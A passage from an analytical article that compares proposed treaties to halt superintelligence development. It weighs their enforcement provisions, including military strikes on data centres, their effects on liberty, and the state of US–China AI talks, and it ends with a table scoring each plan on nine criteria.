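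Material benefits might persuade some of the doubters. Under MIRI's treaty, members could keep buying chips and running existing models, while outsiders could not buy chips. Plan A projects far larger benefits, with the American economy growing by about 50% in 2032 alone. But that figure comes from Kokotajlo and his colleagues' own model, and a finance minister would be unwise to rely on it.

Military data centres may be the hardest part of any negotiation. To make its treaty more acceptable, MIRI would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks there. A government that wanted to cheat would naturally choose one of those sites. The concession might be necessary to get signatures, but it would weaken inspections where each side most needs them.

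### Power in the hands of two governments

Ball's objection to an official monopoly on superintelligence applies less directly to these proposals than to the proposal he had in mind. MIRI's council would prevent everyone, including its own members, from building a superintelligence, so it would not have one to abuse. Plan A would leave development to many companies and publish their research.

MIRI argues that the present course is more dangerous for liberty than a treaty would be. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight, between one and ten people might control it. A treaty would at least give the public time to decide who should have that power. This argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but to anyone who doesn't, MIRI is proposing a large and certain increase in government power to prevent something that may never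 happen.

The increase would be considerable, because members would have to stop people from teaching or publishing banned research, and MIRI suggests that the penalties may need to be severe. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. AI research involves far more people than nuclear weapons design did, and much of it has ordinary uses.

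Other countries would have little say. The United States and China could amend the treaty between themselves, while the other members could only make recommendations. Brazil or India might later be bound by terms it did not accept when it signed. MIRI wants a small council because a small one can act quickly, and it expects other powerful countries to negotiate for seats. Requiring the consent of, say, two thirds of all members for amendments would offer more protection, and officials could still use the emergency powers to move quickly.

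People also worry that governments would monitor everyone's computer. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Alexander's blog, answers that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful attempt to train a model on scattered chips had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale. That is a good answer for now, but MIRI admits that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate. It thinks monitoring them would be wrong even if it worked, and proposes the research ban instead, which would preserve the privacy of people's computers but take away some freedom of inquiry.

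### When enforcement means war

MIRI's draft turns Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes into an article. Any member with credible evidence that a country was building a superintelligence, or was about to start, could take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. These actions are supposed to be proportionate to the danger and a last resort after measures such as sanctions, and the member taking them is supposed to state publicly what would make them stop. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate.

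MIRI argues that countries would act this way whatever a treaty allowed, and that stating the consequences openly makes both cheating and misunderstanding less likely. It cites the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025. These cases show that governments attack facilities they consider dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that such attacks are lawful or work for long. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, but many international lawyers would not count a training run as one. A country that never signed the treaty would also not have agreed to limit its response.

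Iran also had no nuclear weapons. Suppose a government is deciding whether to bomb a data centre in a country that does. Let p be the chance that its evidence is correct, r the chance that the finished project would kill nearly everyone, and w the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. If the government considers these disasters equally bad and expects the strike to end the project, striking reduces the total danger only when

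p × r > w.

With evidence that is 80% reliable, a leader who puts r at 50% would accept up to a 40% risk of nuclear war, while one who puts r at 1% would accept at most a 0.8% risk. The first leader might start a war over a false report, and the second could not credibly threaten anyone. Military deterrence therefore works only if the other side knows how frightened a government is, and it is very dangerous if that government is frightened and wrong.

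The agreement would be easiest to enforce against small countries and hardest against the two most likely to build a superintelligence. Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to address this by targeting chips instead of people. It would be less likely to kill anyone, but soldiers would still be seizing a rival's property on foreign soil, and the plan assumes both countries would agree to put their most valuable computers within reach of the other's army.

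### Where official talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI, but they have not announced negotiations on any limit to its development. In 2024, they reached a narrow understanding that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

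Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement was not in any written statement after the talks.

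MIRI has described how talks like these could gradually lead to a treaty. The governments would begin with a joint declaration and direct lines of communication. They would then confidentially tell each other every year what their most important AI systems can do and where their data centres are. They would test inspections and agree on limits only later. The summits produced part of the first two steps. An exchange of data-centre locations would be a much better sign of progress than another statement about human control, because each government could check the other's list with its own satellites.

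### How the agreements score on the nine criteria

The scores below rate the design of each plan as if the United States and China had signed it and carried it out as written. They don't account for the chance of adoption, which is low for all three. The last column covers what the two governments had announced by the end of November 2026. The dash in that column means they had created no power to limit.

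MIRI's draft and Plan S do best on observable lines, because an inspector can more easily detect a large training run than judge whether a model is safe. Only Plan A fully explains how to use the time gained, but it gets "partly" for authority because it lacks a procedure for settling disagreements about the ceiling. No plan fully meets the verification requirement, because inspectors would have trouble finding small research projects and some of the equipment for monitoring chips is not ready. All three also get "partly" for incentives, since a government that doubts the danger could still prefer to win the race.

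| Criterion | MIRI's draft | Plan S | Plan A | US–China commitments so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Observable line | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Trigger and exit | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Authority to compel | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Verification | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Incentives | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Speed | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
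| Plan for the time gained | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on power | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
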